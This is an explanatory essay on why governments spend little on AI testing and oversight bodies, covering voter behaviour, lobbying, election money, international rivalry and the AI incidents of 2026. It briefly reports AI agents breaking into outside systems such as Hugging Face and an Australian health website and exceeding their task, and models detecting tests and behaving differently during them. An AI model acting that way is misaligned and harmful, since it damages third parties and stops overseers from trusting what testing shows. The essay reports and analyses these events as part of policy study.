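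Voters remember disaster relief for a while. Bechtel and Hainmueller estimate that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe floods raised the governing party's vote share in the affected areas by 7 percentage points in that year's election. A quarter of the gain remained in the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether government should put prevention or relief first. Sixty-nine per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, majorities chose prevention. A smaller survey in 2023, when the pandemic was less prominent, gave similar results.

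The survey also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

Survey answers have no direct consequences for respondents, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention on general election ballots, and voters approved nine. At the usual pass rate, they would have approved about eight. Eleven measures are too few to show that voters are especially enthusiastic about prevention, but the results are evidence against the idea that voters are hostile to it.

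These results are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Survey respondents learned what the governor had spent, which real voters rarely do. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. A politician who believes that nobody will notice has little reason to spend money on prevention or to publicize that spending.

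Support for funding advice to Congress itself may be harder to win. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so not many politicians will argue for hiring more.

The voter explanation fits nuclear regulation worst. The American regulator has kept a large budget for half a century, though in most years all it can show is that no serious accident happened. Fees from the industry help, because they leave taxpayers with little of the cost. Elections also don't explain why governments that never face them think short-term. A blog post from the LSE, a London university, notes that dictators, too, gain more from an eye-catching announcement than from a distant benefit.

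Voters no longer ignore frontier AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an NBC exit poll from the American elections of November 2026, in which two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The testing centre's budget had not changed by then. Worry about AI may take some time to become demand for a particular office that most voters have never heard of.

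### When governments accept a cost now

Some governments do invest early, and the political scientist Alan Jacobs has tried to explain when. He uses the term "policy investment" for a government's decision to make a sacrifice now for a larger public benefit later. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) describes three hurdles: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting distant effects, and the need for institutional capacity to carry the policy through.

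*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) sets out three conditions that make investment likely. Leaders need to feel fairly safe from losing office. Political elites need to agree broadly that the policy will bring benefits and is unlikely to fail. The organised groups that would bear the cost need to find it acceptable, given their alternatives.

The last condition is the most original part of the theory. An earlier article, *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008), argues that pressure from voters explains only how much freedom a government has to act, not how it uses that freedom. Organised groups watch the distant future more closely than most voters do. They will pay now to avoid a larger loss later, but they would rather make someone else pay, so governments are most likely to invest when these groups cannot shift the cost to others.

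Jacobs tested this on pensions. Margaret Thatcher's 1986 reform mostly cut the benefits of future pensioners, and part of the cuts took full effect only in 2010, even though she had a large majority and few institutional obstacles to imposing costs early. In the United States, where power was much more divided, Congress raised payroll taxes in 1977 by more than in any earlier peacetime increase. The cost exceeded 0.4 per cent of national income in each of the first four years. A second reform in 1983 imposed further early costs and was meant to keep the system solvent until 2060. In Jacobs's account, American groups accepted these costs because they had less chance of pushing the burden onto others.

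For AI, the theory is better at explaining why oversight lacks legal powers than why it lacks funding. No company or trade union would notice the cost of a £66 million institute, but a duty to submit models for testing would fall on a few well-organised companies. This fits Britain, which has funded testers generously but put off a law.

Companies can now leave others to bear part of the losses from a failure, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The theory also suggests that they would find a single national regulator more attractive if they faced strict liability, or different rules in dozens of states. The American bills that would replace state laws with federal duties offer companies roughly this bargain.

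Experts also disagree about the benefits of this spending. The *International AI Safety Report* does not rule out either a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress by 2030. A minister who wants to delay spending can find an expert who expects fewer problems from AI.

A government's electoral safety explains less. Rishi Sunak's government was far behind in the polls when it founded the British taskforce, and Finland has kept its foresight system through many changes of government. The EU's AI Act is a harder case, because elected politicians from 27 countries imposed duties on some of the world's richest companies. Imposing those duties may have been easier because most of the companies were American.

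### Lobbying and election money

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why small groups often beat large ones in politics. A rule that costs five companies $1 billion each gives each a strong reason to fight it. If the same rule is worth $30 to each of 300 million people, its total benefits exceed those costs, but hardly anyone will write a letter supporting it.

In 2025 four AI companies spent $48.5 million on lobbying, almost five times what Congress gives the testing centre in a year. Meta spent $26 million, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together $6 million, according to Transformer. Companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and much else, so only part of this spending concerned AI.

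Lobbyists have influence partly because Congress has little expertise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional aides come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. Congress gets much of the expertise it lacks from company briefings, which naturally favour the companies giving them.

Election spending was larger still in 2026, but it came from both sides. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives these figures for September.

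By the end, the side that wanted more regulation had spent more. NDTV Profit puts its total at over $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The two sides' combined spending was nearly 12 times the testing centre's yearly budget.

The effect of this spending is unclear. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won, but many of the 41 were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The two groups' main direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. Fortune (2026) concluded after that race that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

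Other industries had similar trouble. The crypto industry's fund, Fairshake, spent $166 million in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, $64 million of that was spent trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio. The AI groups had copied Fairshake's methods from 2024, when it spent about $200 million, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Election results in contested seats may not show the main effect of this spending, though. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill at all, and nobody can count the bills that go unwritten for this reason.

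The British institute does not fit the industry explanation well, since AI companies' leaders helped prompt its creation and the technology trade association asked for its budget to grow. Industry money therefore better explains why testing is not compulsory than why a testing budget is small.

### Rivalry between countries

Governments also fear that careful checks will help their rivals. Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries each decide whether to delay new models for two months of testing. If both test, each gets a result worth 3. If neither does, each gets 2, because accidents are more common. If only one tests, it falls behind and gets 1, while the other moves ahead and gets 4. Each country does better by not testing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

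Each country does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't. Both therefore skip the tests and get 2, when both could have had 3. An agreement would solve the problem if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Checking takes inspectors and technical skill, so a country that wants such an agreement has another reason to pay for oversight.

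The example applies only where testing causes delay, and much oversight causes none because experts can study a model already on sale or test it while the company finishes other work. Rivalry can even raise spending on oversight and foresight. The Pentagon created its Office of Net Assessment to compare American strength with that of other countries, and the president's request for a larger testing budget includes money for studying Chinese models. Britain spent early partly because it wanted to be known as a leader in AI safety.

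American nuclear power is the clearest example of a government adopting oversight despite international rivalry. In 1954 officials feared that the Soviet Union would be first with civilian reactors, but Congress still required every company to have a licence. In 1974, during the Cold War, it separated the regulator from the promoters. Rivalry did, however, encourage the Atomic Energy Commission to be gentle with the industry at first.

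Governments' wish to promote the AI industry may matter more from day to day. The Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre, will probably find it easier to defend a standard that helps companies sell their products than a report on faults in those products. This affects the testers' work more than their budget.

### Experts and information inside companies

Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and governments cannot match the salaries those companies offer. Transformer gives the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but makes its money selling chips, so its advice on export rules is hardly neutral.

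Fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices help a little. Private money usually funds them, and critics complain that too many have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks they do good on balance, but he asks why Congress borrows staff from the private sector when it could hire them directly.

Expert oversight is also getting more expensive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. One concerns software that helps American judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but any competent statistician could check them if a court ordered the company to disclose them. With frontier models, even full access may not be enough, because some can detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost rated all six cases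 alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, a testing body with a flat budget will understand less each year.

The scarcity of experts explains slow hiring much better than it explains small budgets, because a government that wants expensive experts has to budget more. Britain budgeted more and relaxed its pay rules. Congress also found experts when it wanted them. The technology team at its audit office has grown from 49 staff to more than 100.

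The Office of Technology Assessment is the worst fit, because it already had the experts and Congress let them go. Its last budget would be worth about $45 million today, but Zach Graves, who has argued for rebuilding it, told Transformer that an equivalent office would now need closer to $100 million.

A lack of experts may still keep budgets low indirectly. Legislators who have never had good technical advice may not realise what they are missing, and nobody asks for an office that legislators have never used.

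### Findings that make enemies

An accurate report can do more political damage to its writers than a useless one. The many people who benefit from it may never read it, but the official whose project it criticises will remember it. The congressional office's paper on missile defence angered conservatives. More recently, a House committee voted to halve the budget of Congress's auditors after the auditors found that the White House was unlawfully withholding money. The intelligence director closed the team behind *Global Trends* after rejecting its latest draft.

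Almost all the evidence for this explanation comes from such cases, and the people who close an office usually give another reason. Timing is one way to test the explanation. Congress raised the technology office's staff limit for fiscal 1985, the year after the missile defence paper, and did not close the office until 1995. The enemies it made may have hurt it later, but they could do little harm while the other party controlled the House.

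The European closures fit that explanation even less well. Denmark's technology board and the Flemish institute both lost their public funding without any well-known quarrel with a minister. Germany's office has survived unwelcome findings, such as its doubts about fusion. Its cross-party control may help, because members who helped commission a study have less reason to treat its conclusion as an attack.

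Fear of unwelcome findings probably affects publication more than budgets. When the American administration stopped its testing centre from publishing assessments, it did not change the centre's funding.

### The case for spending little

Governments might also spend little because spending more would be wasteful. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best general case for this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared anticipation, trying to prevent dangers before they appear, with resilience, the ability to recover and learn from those that do. He argued that when nobody knows which danger is coming, most money spent on anticipation goes toward the wrong dangers. He also argued that a society that experiments freely becomes richer and more skilled, which helps it cope with whatever happens.

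The record of forecasting supports him. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on two decades of predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average they did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts most popular with the media tended to do worse. Some forecasters in Tetlock's later work did much better, but their predictions were short-term and on narrow questions, unlike those in a report on the world in 2045.

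Early rules can also cause harm, as President Trump argued about nuclear power in a 2025 order. With AI, a licensing rule might delay a system that finds cancers earlier. Patients who die for lack of a product are harder to see than the victims of an accident, so officials may be too cautious. The voter explanation predicts that they will not be cautious enough, and both explanations could be right about different decisions.

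A third argument is that others do the work better. Ron Packard made this argument against the technology office in 1995, and supporters of private auditing now make it about AI. Insurers and customers may also punish a careless developer faster than a government would.

Voters and governments can neglect prevention even when it pays. An early version of Healy's study found that a dollar of prevention saved $8.30 in damage. This matters because, as the economics website Econlib noted in a post on Healy's work, ignoring prevention would be sensible if it didn't work. The evidence does not transfer directly to AI, because engineers have long records of floods and know how to build a dam.

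AI testing institutes mostly measure existing models, so Tetlock's evidence against long-range forecasts has little bearing on their work. For example, British testers didn't need a forecast to break a chatbot's safeguards and tell the developer how they did it.

Wildavsky's own remedy, resilience, also depends on oversight, because a society can learn from its mistakes only if somebody notices them. In July 2026 British testers took three days to notice that their agents had gone beyond their task, and an EU commissioner complained that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Resilience needs monitoring, incident reports and investigators, which cost money. Resilience also assumes that society can recover from the mistake, which is doubtful for an engineered pandemic.

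Private testers are good at protecting the company that pays them, but they have less reason to look for harm to people who are not customers. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI did not have to consider Hugging Face's losses in advance.

By a rough calculation, a testing centre needs to achieve little to justify a larger budget. Raising the American budget from $10 million to $100 million would cost an extra $90 million a year, which would be worth paying if it lowered the yearly chance of a $9 billion accident by one percentage point. Nobody can prove that it would, but sceptics have to be fairly confident that the reduction would be smaller. They have a stronger case against licensing, which could cost companies and their customers far more than $90 million.

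The argument does not explain Washington's behaviour well. Michael Kratsios, science adviser to a president whose administration opposes compulsory licences, agreed that the centre needed more money. If officials had kept its budget at $10 million because they thought more would be wasted, the president would probably not have asked for $28 million.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

If governments wait for a scare before paying for oversight and foresight, the events of 2026 should have led them to spend more. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm or near miss that pushes an issue up the agenda. John Kingdon, who popularized the idea in the 1980s, warned that an event is seldom enough. Somebody must also have a worked-out proposal, and the people in power must want it.

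Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that he expected American AI policy to follow this pattern, with long quiet periods alternating with short bursts of legislation, perhaps after "some scary thing happens". Several events of that kind occurred within months of his comment.

| Country | Main events | What the government did next | New money for oversight by early December |
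|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their agents had broken into outside systems | Announced a security package on 24 October | £120 million for the AI Security Institute |
| United States | The same disclosures | Held a hearing, signed a voluntary accord and set up a task force | None enacted |
| Australia | An OpenAI agent broke into a government health website in June, which became public in September | Planned stricter rules | No clear sum |

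Britain seems to support the theory. It announced more funding about three months after the July disclosures, and two days after governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the funding in the context of these events.

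The website shutdowns are very unlikely to have caused the funding increase, because the money was part of the budget of 28 October and governments do not usually settle such sums in two days. The July incidents are a more likely cause, but not the only one. The institute already existed and could use the money, the technology industry had asked for the increase, and a budget was due anyway. Britain might have raised the funding without any incident, though probably by less.

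The incidents may have had more influence on how Britain divided its security package, most of which went to defence against attacks rather than to the institute. Healy and Malhotra found a similar pattern in American disaster policy. Officials told them that the focus had shifted towards relief partly because critics of the responses to a 1989 earthquake and a 1992 hurricane had concentrated on the failure to help victims. After a frightening event, politicians tend to pay to fix whatever the public saw go wrong. For AI in 2026, that was weak computer security, while the training and testing that had produced the agents were much harder to see.

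Australia should have been an easier test, because its own government was the victim. OpenAI's agent broke into the website in June, but the government heard about it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", though its direct effects were minor. The government responded by planning tougher rules. It had already announced its own AI safety institute in November 2025, so the breach did not prompt that decision. New rules also cost the Australian government less than new testers, and most of the burden would fall on an American company.

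In the United States, the president's request for $28 million and the bill for $20 million both came before the July disclosures. At a House hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, the bill's sponsor cited the attack on Hugging Face as proof that the centre was urgently needed, FedScoop reported. All the conditions Kingdon described seemed to be in place, including a proposal and support from both parties.

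The measures that followed required no money from Congress. Under the White House accord, companies pay for their own auditors, and the president created his task force without Congress. In the spring, the administration had responded to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models with export controls, which also required no vote on funding. New funding did require a vote, and Congress passed only a stopgap law that mostly continued the previous amounts.

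The British government, by contrast, writes its own budget and can normally count on Parliament to pass it. Three countries are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes. The American stopgap law also expires on 11 December, and Congress could still give the centre more money in whatever replaces it.
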